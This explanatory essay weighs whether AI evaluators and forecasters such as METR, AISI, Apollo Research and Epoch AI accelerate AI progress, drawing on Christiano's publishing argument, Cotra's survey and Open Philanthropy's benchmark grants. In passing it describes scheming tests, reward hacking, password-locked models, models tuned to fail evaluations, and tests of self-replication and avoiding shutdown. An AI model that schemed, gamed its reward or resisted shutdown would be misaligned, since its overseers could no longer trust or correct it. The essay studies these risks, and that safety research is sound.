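# Do AI evaluation and forecasting organizations speed up AI development?

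## What do AI evaluators and forecasters publish, and how could it speed up AI development?

AI evaluators test what AI systems can do. AI forecasters collect data on how fast those systems improve and extend the trends into the future. Donors and governments that want to reduce the risks of advanced AI fund much of this work, hoping that companies, officials and the public will make better decisions if they can see what is coming. AI companies and the investors who fund their next systems can read the results too, so work meant to reduce risk might also bring more powerful AI sooner.

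### The organizations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The charitable-giving group Giving What We Can recommended it to donors in its early days, and foundations and individuals still provide most of its funding. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Its publications include evaluations of single models (GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026), reviews of the companies' own risk reports, an open-source platform for running agent tests, and the trend in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length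 of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does similar work as part of the British government's Cabinet Office. It reports a taxpayer-funded budget of £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million. AI companies let AISI test models before release. AISI has also given away many of its tools, starting in 2024 with Inspect, the evaluation software on which METR built its own platform. That year it also offered a bounty for new evaluations and agent software, and in 2025 it published a protocol for experiments on how to get the best performance out of a model.

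Apollo Research, founded in 2023, tests AI systems for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists a pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model and the first published evidence that leading models can scheme. Philanthropists funded the organization at first. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose written into its charter, and that investors had funded a product arm. It now offers a tool that monitors coding agents, while philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research.

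Epoch AI is the forecaster of the four, though it also runs tests. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it began as a group of volunteers who started collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021. The nonprofit now publishes a free database of more than 3,200 AI systems, with estimates of their *training compute* (the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one), and it tracks chips and data centers. It also built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, as its largest donor, with $22.7 million given in October 2026 alone. The page also lists organizations that Epoch has worked with or for, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office and two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia.

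### One bug, measured and then trained on

To illustrate most of the vocabulary, suppose a calendar program crashes whenever a user enters 29 February. An agent gets a copy of the code and an instruction to fix the crash. When the agent stops, automated tests run. One enters 29 February, and a few hundred others check that the rest of the calendar still works.

The instruction and its condition for success together make up a *task*. The tests are the *grader*, the program or procedure that checks whether the agent did the task correctly. A language model only produces text, so it needs software, called the *scaffold* or harness, that opens files, runs commands, keeps notes and lets it work in steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that a test of an agent is always a test of the scaffold and the model together.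 A better scaffold may let the same model fix a bug that it missed before.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. For the calendar, evaluators might reword the instruction, add a debugging tool, allow more attempts, or train the model further on similar bugs. To rule out a danger, they need to do this thoroughly, because a model that fails with a poor scaffold may succeed with a good one, which somebody else may well build later.

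A few hundred such bugs with a fixed scoring rule make a *benchmark*, which lets people compare AI systems. One real example is SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from problems that users reported in popular Python projects. A fix counts only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm. A small change would turn the calendar example into one. Suppose the bug lets a stranger read other people's appointments. The instruction would tell the agent to break in, and the grader would check whether the agent obtained a file it should not have been able to access. Real evaluations are far more elaborate (the AI Security Institute has run models through simulated cyberattacks with many steps), but they also combine an instruction, a scaffold and a way of grading the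 outcome.

Running an evaluation does not change the model. An evaluator might run the agent on the calendar bug twenty times, count six passes and report 30%. A developer can take the same package and train a model on it. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model makes many attempts, the grader scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the kind of attempt that passed more likely. The calendar, its bug and its tests are then an *RL environment*, a simulated task with a grader whose score serves as the reward.

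Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that developers use the same package for reinforcement learning (RL), benchmarking, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recordings of successful attempts. An employee of a company that builds environments estimated that demand for RL was perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks.

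A package that measures well does not always train well. If attempts at the calendar bug all fail or all pass, the training procedure has nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Bugs that no current model can fix are useful in a benchmark, because they leave room to measure later progress. Cheating is a problem for both benchmarks and training, but it does more damage in training. If the agent can look up a later version of the calendar's code and copy the repair, an evaluator gets a misleading score, while a developer gets a model that has learned to look for the answer.

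### Two routes to faster AI

The first way evaluators could speed up AI development is by giving developers a method, a set of tasks or a training signal that they lacked. How much this helps depends on what the evaluator shares. A developer learns little from a bare score of 30% on calendar bugs beyond roughly where its model is weak. Its engineers could put the code of a good scaffold into a product within days, and they could follow a careful account of elicitation almost like a recipe. The developer can also use the tasks and graders directly in training. Even if it keeps them out of training, its researchers can try one change after another and keep whatever raises the score.

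Anthropic writes that evaluations "help accelerate development" and give researchers metrics to optimize against. It also says that a team with evaluations can move to a new model in days, while competitors without them spend weeks on testing. But this is advice to companies about writing their own tests. It makes the first route plausible but doesn't show that an outsider's tests add anything to what a developer already has.

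Methods can reach industry through departing employees as well as through documents. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) reports that a co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating work tasks.

In the second route, investors and executives learn that AI is stronger, or improving faster, than they had thought, and they spend more. This doesn't require any transfer of technique. Suppose an investor believes that agents can fix one calendar-type bug in ten and are barely improving. She then reads that they now fix three in ten and that the figure doubled within a year. She concludes that a saleable programming agent is much closer than she had assumed and invests in a developer. The developer buys chips and hires researchers, and its next model arrives earlier. An executive who reads the same figure and moves staff from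 another project to coding agents has much the same effect.

Any step in that chain can fail. The investor may already have known the figure, or may not believe it. She may take the money out of another AI company, or the chips may be sold out. A disappointing result can also make investors more reluctant. Still, Epoch wants people to use its work when they make investment decisions. In a 2025 description of itself, it called up-to-date data on AI trends crucial for decisions about investment as well as governance, and Sequoia engaged it to research trends in scaling up RL.

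The two routes call for different precautions. An evaluator that publishes only a score and keeps its tasks and scaffold secret gives developers little help in improving their models, but the score can still attract investment. A confidential report to one developer doesn't reach investors, but it may help that developer get more out of its model.

### Faster than it would have been

A developer can use an evaluator's work without going faster because of it. The relevant quantity is *counterfactual acceleration*, the difference between how fast AI advances with a piece of work and how fast it would have advanced without it. An example with invented numbers shows how far this quantity can differ from first impressions.

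Suppose an evaluator publishes an improvement to its scaffold on 1 January that raises the pass rate on calendar-type bugs from 30% to 45%, and a leading developer adopts it within the week. The developer would otherwise have found the same improvement on 1 July, so it has the technique about six months early, but this doesn't bring AI as a whole forward by six months. If better bug-fixing makes the developer's own research 2% faster, it gains 2% of about 182 days by 1 July, which is a little under four days. After that, its speed is the same as it would have been anyway, so the lead stays at about four days.

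Now suppose that the leading developer had been using the same improvement privately since the previous autumn. It gains nothing from the publication, even if its engineers praise the work and copy the tidier code. A smaller rival that would have needed another year to find the technique does benefit. The publication doesn't improve the most capable system at first, but the leader may speed up if a rival is close behind.

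The same test applies to investment. If a forecast leads an investor to commit $1 billion in January that she would otherwise have committed in March, its effect is to bring the investment forward by two months, not to add $1 billion.

In real cases, the 1 July date is the hard part to establish, because nobody can observe when the developer would have reached the same point on its own. Outsiders can often see that a developer uses a published technique or quotes a published trend, but they can rarely see what it already had in private.

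Prices give some idea of how much free material saves developers. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced a single training task at $200 to $2,000. At those prices, a public set of 300 ordinary tasks would cost $60,000 to $600,000 to replace, while contracts with one supplier often run to six or seven figures a quarter. According to a press report they cite, Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in one year. A free set of routine tasks saves such a buyer very little. These prices are a poorer guide to the value of a new kind of test, which might help a developer decide what tasks to order.

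### Harm or benefit

People who consider acceleration harmful usually worry about losing time to prepare. METR expects that AI systems will probably be able to do most of what humans can do at some point, with potential for "both enormous good and enormous harm", and that humanity could lose control of them. It also warns that events could move too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious. If METR is right, the months before such systems arrive can be used for safety research, legislation and agreements between companies, and shortening that time does some harm. Losing four days may be tolerable, but the larger concern is that many organizations each shorten the time by four days, or that one shortens it by much more.

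Others worry about the harm done by delay. HM Treasury reports that AI helps clinicians in the National Health Service analyze more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month and has cut the average wait for a follow-up scan from 6.3 days to 5.6. People who expect much larger gains of this kind from better systems will think that each month of delay means patients are treated late. It is possible to take both concerns seriously, and the British government tries to. The statement that gives the X-ray figures also announced the extra £120 million for AISI.

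Epoch AI's staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and the organization takes no side. It acknowledges that some of its projects may advance AI and others may slow it down, and says that it chooses them for what they add to public understanding. Its staff would therefore disagree about whether four days of acceleration was harmful or beneficial.

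## What is the case for publishing capability information despite the risk of acceleration?

In July 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, argued for publishing far more about what AI systems can do. The center's evaluations team, which later became METR, had asked him to write up his views. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, testing software, results and impressions of where particular agents were strong or weak. He even favored sharing small improvements in agent design when evaluators couldn't easily separate them from the results. He accepted that this might draw more money into AI or make researchers more effective, but thought it would still make a catastrophe less likely.

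He had encouraged the team to start testing agents, so he was not neutral. He did not claim that his argument was complete or convincing, but he noted that opponents of sharing had mostly not written down their own arguments.

The team itself was more cautious in practice. Around the start of August it published an account of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, without transcripts or details of the agents. It reported how many agents completed each task, which made it hard to compare one company's model with another's. One reader worried that companies might compete for the best score if they could see such comparisons.

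### Agents that work in readable steps

Christiano began with how people built agents in 2023. AutoGPT, a popular open-source example, asked a language model for the next step toward a goal, carried out the step, reported the result to the model and asked again. An agent like this working on the calendar bug might write that it should find where the program computes the length of February, then open that file, then propose a change. A supervisor could read each step and stop the agent at any of them.

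The alternative is to train a system *end to end*. Developers reward it for the final result, and training finds whatever internal process produces that result, whether or not people can follow it.

Christiano thought the readable kind was much safer. A language model that proposes one step at a time predicts what a person would do, so it will tend to avoid steps that people would find unacceptable, even if those steps would serve the goal. Developers also don't have to define success as a number, which a system could learn to raise in ways they didn't intend (*reward hacking*). And better scaffolds let developers reach the same level of ability with smaller models. Christiano believed a model is more likely to hide aims of its own when developers optimize something large and complex as a single unit, so smaller models would reduce that danger.

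If he was right, some of the acceleration that evaluators caused would at least favor a safer kind of AI. He put limited weight on this. He tentatively guessed that better agent designs did more good than harm, but he would have discouraged anyone from improving agents as a safety strategy. Better agents would also attract investment in AI generally and leave less time to react to its dangers.

### The overhang argument, with numbers

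An *overhang* is a stock of cheap improvements that nobody has made yet. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano wrote that if they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, small investments could produce large gains. If everyone ignored agents until they became profitable, investment would then surge and the gains would arrive all at once, on top of models that were already powerful. Earlier work on agents would achieve some of those gains sooner and leave fewer for the later rush.

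He reasoned about hardware in the same way. If AI companies buy every available chip this year, next year's models get a boost, but further boosts have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips and then to build new factories. He even thought the world would have been safer if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers, because each further step would then have been very hard to pay for. By 2023 he considered general acceleration harmful on balance, because society had started to prepare seriously and companies were already scaling up alarmingly fast.

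He guessed that if better agents bring AI progress forward by one day now, later progress would be about half a day slower, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of preparation will be worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful as it is now, because researchers can then study failures in systems close to the ones that worry them, and because governments respond mainly to what AI can already do.

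Let *r* be the number of days that come back later for each day gained now, and *v* the value of a later day, measured in present days. The net value of speeding up by one day is then

*r* × *v* − 1.

Christiano's central guesses are that half a day comes back later and that a later day is worth twice as much as a present one. The net result is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the benefit offsets the loss. If no time comes back, the result is −1, the loss of a full day. If 0.9 days come back, it is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = +0.8. The table also shows the results if a later day is worth no more than a present one, or four times as much.

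| Days that come back later | Later day worth 1 present day | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Nobody has measured either number. Christiano thought that a later day might often be worth much more than two present days. For policy, he considered one day in 2023 far better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. He said a later day would be worth little more than a present one if the most valuable policy research comes from altruists who would do it even while AI still looked weak, but he didn't find this very plausible.

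Several readers instead questioned whether the half day would be regained. One pointed out that engineers who build agents now also learn how to build them, and can do more with the next model. In that case early work speeds up later work, and little or none of the time is regained. Christiano had heard this argument before and thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. Another reader noted that people get the half day back only if they survive the next jump in capability, which might itself be the catastrophe.

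Christiano's explanation of his half-day estimate also gives a reason to lower it now. He noted that *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings everything forward by a day. It is positive in neglected areas and negative in heavily funded ones. Agents were a favorable case because they were neglected, but the budget that Anthropic discussed for training environments suggests that they no longer are. If *r* has fallen to 0.1, speeding up by a day is a net loss of 0.8 of a present day, even if later days are worth double. Christiano expected *r* for software work in general to stay above zero, so it may not have fallen that far, but 0.5 is harder to defend than it was.

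These figures are all his guesses about improvements to agents. He used the same half day as an example when discussing investment in AI more broadly. He thought earlier spending was harmful, but much less so than his readers might expect.

### Who learns from a published result

Christiano had a broader argument that would apply even if agents were no safer than anything else. He thought wide understanding of AI capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, especially over the following few years, when he expected the main danger to be that AI would take humanity by surprise.

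A developer that underestimates its model may spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly assumes its model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano also expected dangerous capabilities to be a major reason for governments to act, and thought information about them would matter more for policy than for investment.

Christiano weighed these benefits against two ways publication could speed up AI, by attracting investment and by improving research, and considered both effects real but small. He argued that people who work with language models every day already have a good feel for them, so published results mostly inform everyone else. The people most eager to scale up AI were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would add little. He believed that recent progress had come mainly from scale and efficiency, which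 don't require detailed knowledge of what models get wrong.

He also doubted that particular ideas depended much on anyone publishing them. His example was *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it even before the company trained GPT-3.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harms of acceleration. He thought that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. If the cut is 20%, his ratio implies that acceleration adds back only 2% to 4%. His conclusion would therefore hold even if acceleration did a few times more harm than he guessed. It is more sensitive to doubts about the benefit. Someone who expects companies and officials to ignore the evidence might put the benefit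 at 1%, and would then oppose publication even if they agreed with everything Christiano wrote about acceleration.

He saw no safe default when the estimates were this uncertain, because keeping the public ignorant could also end in catastrophe. But he accepted that a small group shouldn't act alone against the judgment of most informed people, and said he would become more skeptical about sharing if a majority of some relevant community turned out to oppose it.

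### Habryka's objection and the turn to reinforcement learning

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, thought that sharing capability information was probably good overall, but he rejected the claim that better agents would be safer. He said that AutoGPT did not really work and that he knew of almost no task on which splitting the work into separate sub-processes beat a well-written prompt. He expected developers to train agents end to end, with reinforcement learning in complicated game-like environments. He considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop if the goal is to keep it easy to check and control.

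Another reader offered a counterexample, an agent called Voyager that played Minecraft fairly well. Its creators had removed parts of its scaffold one at a time and found that the parts mattered. Habryka agreed it was a good example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly with reinforcement learning. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, and offered to bet that models would gain more and more from written reasoning and tools.

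Habryka's forecast of how developers would train agents has held up better. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed Chetan Rane, who heads the agent and environment business at Scale AI, a supplier of training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple. Rane said more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is one vendor's description of its own orders, and it doesn't show what share of their computing power developers use for reinforcement learning. It agrees with the demand estimate Barber and Denain heard, although that also came from a company that sells environments.

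In the same exchange, Christiano also predicted that even models trained end to end would appear to reason in steps people can follow, and would use tools through interfaces made for people. This prediction has held up well. Leading models write out long chains of reasoning before they act, and Kantrowitz gives the example of an agent that learns to use banking websites by practicing in a simulation of one.

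These readable steps don't restore the safety argument, which depended on how agents are rewarded. Christiano favored *process-based* reinforcement learning, in which an overseer rates a proposed action, perhaps after reading a justification, and the reward does not depend on the action's results. For the calendar bug, the overseer would judge the planned change to the February calculation before anyone ran it. In a typical coding environment, the reward depends on the test results, so an agent that fools the tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the bug. Christiano had hoped that agents could become about as useful as people before reward hacking became serious, but that hope depended on developers not training them toward measurable goals.

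People also disagree about how much the written reasoning reveals. Habryka predicted that it would reflect less faithfully how models reach their answers. A later commenter replied that models have trouble combining even two facts unless they write down the intermediate step, and that larger models do little better. Someone answered that models get most questions right without visible reasoning and need to write it out only for the hardest problems. If so, a supervisor can see how a model solves problems at the edge of its ability, but may learn little about plans the model finds easy.

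### The argument without safer agents

Christiano favored publication because understanding is valuable and because readable agents are safer, and he thought either reason was enough on its own. One commenter who was much less sure than Christiano about agents still supported substantial sharing for the first reason alone.

Most of the case for publishing therefore holds without the claim about safer agents. The overhang argument requires agents to be neglected, but it doesn't require them to be safe. The benefits to developers and officials don't depend on how anyone trains agents.

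Christiano's low estimate of acceleration is harder to apply to tasks and evaluation software, which were on his list of things to share. He could treat them as harmless partly because progress seemed to come from scale. Developers now use tasks and graders to train agents, so an evaluator who publishes a good set may be giving them training material. This does not overturn his estimate that the benefit of sharing is 5 to 10 times the harm, because a large developer can replace routine tasks cheaply. But scores and task sets need separate estimates, and his ratio is easier to believe for scores.

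*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay, challenges the premise that outsiders learn the most. It argues that METR's time-horizon graph is now more useful to AI companies, their suppliers and investors than to the general public, because so many people use leading AI systems every day and already have a good sense of what they can do. The essay extends to everyone roughly the point Christiano made about developers in 2023. It gives no measurements to support this claim, and the claim is less persuasive for dangerous capabilities, because using a chatbot at work tells a person very little about how the same model would perform in a cyberattack.

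### A survey of people who worry about AI risk

A few weeks after Christiano's post, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was preparing to fund this kind of work through a request for proposals (RFP). Researchers would measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She worried about the *unilateralist's curse*. If ten people can each launch a project alone and nine think it harmful, the tenth may launch it anyway, and that person is likely the one who most overestimates its benefits.

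Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*, surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing catastrophic AI risk for several years. In her email to them, which the survey reproduces, she wrote, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI". She believed that two benefits outweighed this risk. Better measurements would convince more people that powerful AI was close, if it really was, and would make it possible to tie precautions to what AI systems can do.

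Thirty people replied. On first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. When Cotra asked for their considered view, leaving aside whether the money could do more good elsewhere, 11 called the project positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose "negative". Twenty-five rated how independently they had thought about the question at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had opposed the project, 25 of the 47 people asked, or 53%, would still have favored it. But choosing a different 47 people could have changed the result. Cotra tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. She hoped the result would hold under many reasonable ways of choosing the group.

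A reader of the results objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding for work on AI risk. She chose whom to survey and told them she wanted to launch the project, and their answers were not anonymous. Respondents who hoped for a grant one day had a reason not to vote against her. The eight sets of answers she had permission to publish don't show whether this affected the results. Four of the eight respondents felt torn at first. Three of them ended up leaning positive and the fourth had no idea, which could reflect careful thought, deference or a wish to stay on good terms with a funder.

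The survey was not independent of Christiano's argument either. He was one of the 17 respondents who agreed to be named, along with Habryka, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. His vote made no difference to the totals, but many of the other respondents had probably heard his argument. He was also married to Cotra, who disclosed this and barred his center's evaluations team from applying.

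Some of the written answers are more informative than the votes. Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, felt confident about the project but even more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations, which he thought were less directly aligned with advancing AI in general. Daniel Kokotajlo also voted "positive", but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. Habryka leaned positive. He would have considered a $5 million training run on a large variety of game environments bad, but smaller runs that adapted existing models for less than about $1 million probably good.

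Nate Soares of MIRI, who answered "no idea", doubted the benefit more than he feared the harm. He accepted that society needs some way to see what AI can do, but thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He thought even accurate evaluations might achieve little, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do when dangerous capabilities appeared. He expected developers to train their systems until the warning signs disappeared, carry on in some other way, or realize the danger and slow down a great deal. He would have preferred to work on hard limits on capabilities right away, and could imagine evaluations helping to set and enforce them. Christiano's ratio is weakest against this kind of doubt, which lowers the expected benefit without lowering the expected harm.

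### The grants that followed

Open Philanthropy went ahead with the project in November 2023, splitting it into two calls for proposals, one for benchmarks of agents and another for wider research on the effects of language models. In the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged a plausible argument that such work could accelerate dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were greater. It refused to fund projects whose main aim was a better agent, but allowed incidental improvements because each grantee had to run at least one agent on the new tasks. Its webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, also suggested that researchers could sometimes reduce the risk by not releasing a benchmark.

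The funder closed its call for benchmark proposals in July 2024, after awarding $25 million in grants. Eleven of those grants, totaling about $13.1 million, show the kind of work it was paying for.

Hacking benchmarks received the most funding, about $5.8 million. Percy Liang's team at Stanford received about half of it, $2,937,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Stanford University — LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*). New York University received $2,077,350 (Good Ventures, *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*), and the University of Illinois Foundation received $800,000 (Open Philanthropy, *University of Illinois Foundation — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*).

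Three grants totaling another $2.7 million paid for tests of whether AI can do AI research. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* describes the largest, $1,052,500 for evaluations of how far agents can speed up AI research and development. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* describes an $863,143 grant for Arvind Narayanan's project, and its *Trustees of Boston University — LLM Research Benchmark* describes a $756,396 grant for testing models on academic machine-learning research.

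Grants for benchmarks of software engineering and office work totaled $2.3 million: $1,045,620 (Good Ventures, *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*), $739,866 (Good Ventures, *University of California, Berkeley — Software Engineering Benchmark*) and $547,452 (Open Philanthropy, *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*). Another $1.7 million funded a test of whether models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research (Good Ventures, *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*), and $532,400 funded contests between models and human forecasters (Open Philanthropy, *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments*).

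About $5 million of the $13.1 million paid for tests of programming, office work and AI research, which are skills that AI companies want to improve and sell. Open Philanthropy funded these tests because it wanted early warning of agents that could cause mass destruction, and also of agents that could replace people in large professions or greatly speed up technological research. A test that warns of the latter also measures commercial progress. Uesato's reason for being more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations therefore applies less to these grants than to the hacking grants.

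*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a 2024 forum post, criticized two of the grants for supporting professors who were themselves building agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton software project, described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind the open-source programming agent OpenDevin. Max Nadeau had said when presenting the funder's webinar that grantees would need to put some effort into a capable agent, since a weak one would understate what existing models could do, but that he expected them to spend most of their effort on measurement.

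In a reply to *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, one commenter argued that a new benchmark can speed up research by giving developers a target, but that they would probably have aimed at a comparable benchmark without it. The commenter thought outsiders who want to know where AI stands would be less likely to get the same help elsewhere. This argument is sensible, but it assumes that a comparable target exists. The commenter also thought that the concern about acceleration might grow as AI came closer to having major effects, and suspected that most such benchmarks would turn out to be underwhelming.

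The call for wider research was much smaller, with $2 million in grants by the time it closed in May 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*. One grant funded a panel of experts to forecast AI capabilities and their economic effects. This is almost certainly the panel in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, which received $1,071,000 over two years. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Red-line Evaluations* describes another grant to the institute, of $125,000, to define and forecast "red-line" evaluations of advanced AI.

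None of the 17 named respondents appears to have publicly withdrawn their answer since 2023. This is weak evidence of what they think now, because nobody seems to have repeated the survey, and they answered before agents attracted so much investment and reinforcement learning became the usual way to train agents.

Open Philanthropy kept funding evaluation work. In February 2025 it opened a new call for benchmarks relevant to global catastrophes, research on evaluation methods, and better access to models for outside testers. It explained that some existing benchmarks were already saturated or nearly so, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to show further progress. It also warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them.

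## Do dangerous-capability tests and agent scaffolds give developers new methods?

A model's failure with a poor scaffold is weak evidence that the model is safe, so people who test for dangerous capabilities spend much of their time finding ways to make models perform better. Developers also have commercial reasons to want better performance.

### Why evaluators work on the models they test

In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) gave several reasons to try to improve a model's performance when testing it. Someone who steals the model, or an employee of the developer, could train it further. Even if nobody can alter the model, many users will try prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability, and this adjustment is harder to hide if the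 evaluator is trying to improve the model's performance.

METR suggested that evaluators could check their methods on a *password-locked* model, which researchers train to perform well only when the prompt contains a certain password. If evaluators can't get the model to perform well without the password, they would probably also miss abilities they don't know about in other models.

When METR tested early versions of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, a little work on the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. In the time it had with the models, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do.

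METR's guidelines separate failures by how easily someone could fix them. Suppose an agent repairs half of the calendar bug from the earlier example and suggests that a colleague do the rest. METR would call this failure *spurious*, because a little training or a better prompt would probably remove it on every kind of task. If the agent reasons wrongly about how leap years work, there is no obvious fix, and METR would call the failure *real*. Other failures involve *tradeoffs*. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, and telling it to hurry would help on this task but might hurt on others.

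Evaluators then work on the failures using a set of practice tasks and take the final score from a separate set, to avoid just tuning the agent to the test. On the final set, they can repair a spurious failure by hand and let the agent carry on, or count the attempt as a success. This lets them estimate what a better agent would achieve without building one, so the corrected score gives developers no code to copy. But the guidelines also ask evaluators to make a good-faith effort to fix real failures on the practice tasks. METR described the scheme as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in full.

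### Where a developer could copy an improvement

METR takes many of its measurements with ReAct, a simple loop much like AutoGPT's. For the calendar bug, the scaffold would first send the model the instruction, a list of tools and an explanation of how to call them. Each time the model replied with a command, the scaffold would run it, add the output to the conversation and send everything back. It would repeat this until the model submitted its fix or used up its budget of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

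An evaluator can improve several parts of the loop. For example, if the agent submits its repair untested with most of its token budget left, the evaluator can add a running count of remaining tokens and a reminder to check the work. Anyone who reads about this change can copy it within minutes. A better file-editing tool takes longer to write, but developers can copy it too if the evaluator publishes the code.

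Other improvements change how the agent chooses what to do. Triframe, METR's more complicated scaffold, prompts the model for strategic advice before every action. Several copies of the model then propose actions, other copies compare them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. A competent engineer could rebuild this from the description. An earlier METR agent chose among eight proposed actions using a separate model that METR trained on 8,947 human ratings. A developer could copy that idea from the description but would have to collect its own ratings.

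Notes on why agents fail may be more useful to a developer than any of this code. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sometimes ended its work by offering further help to a user who did not exist. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its plan to the end, found that the result wasn't very good and submitted it anyway. In one task that allowed only a few queries, Opus used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the answers. A developer could try to train away each of these habits. But developers can read enormous numbers of their own models' transcripts, so they have probably seen most of these habits already.

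### From withholding to publishing

In early 2023 ARC Evals, as METR was then called, did not publish new capabilities or techniques by default. It was testing whether a model could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For these tests, it fine-tuned models to act as agents and gave them a small scaffold with three commands: one to run code on a server, one to let the model write out its reasoning, and one to start a new copy of the model to work on part of the task.

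The team knew this could do harm. A startup might see a model run a scam in a test and build a product on the same ability, or the techniques might leak. The team also worried that people would try to raise a score that explicitly measured something bad.

The worry resembles the one about gain-of-function research in biology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how dangerous it could become. ARC Evals responded to its version of the worry by arguing that developers and the public were already working hard to make models more capable, so the evaluators' contribution would be tolerable as long as it was a small part of the total. It added that if somebody was going to discover a dangerous ability, it might be better for a safety evaluator to find it first. The team also planned an oversight board of people less excited about the project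 than its own staff.

The first reply is stronger for AI than for biology. A laboratory may be the only place where a particular modified virus exists, while thousands of engineers try to improve language models every day, so an evaluator's secrecy delays other people less. The second reply is convincing only if the evaluator keeps the discovery quiet or tells people who can act on it, because publishing the technique straight away gives everyone else little time to prepare.

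The August 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude still followed the cautious policy, but by March 2024 the team was sharing much more, as Christiano had urged. METR released guidance on running evaluations and recommended the public part of its task collection as a starting point for the practice set described in METR (2024). In a separate report the same month, METR (2024) described four versions of its agent in order of complexity. It linked to the code of the two simplest and gave a few sentences, without code, on each of the two stronger ones. It later published the code of another simple agent, Modular.

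METR shared designs that were unlikely to teach a leading developer much. It said in its guidelines that it expected AI companies to have "significantly better agents", with better web browsing, image use and ways to handle long tasks. METR now publishes transcripts and notes on failures that the 2023 policy would not have allowed.

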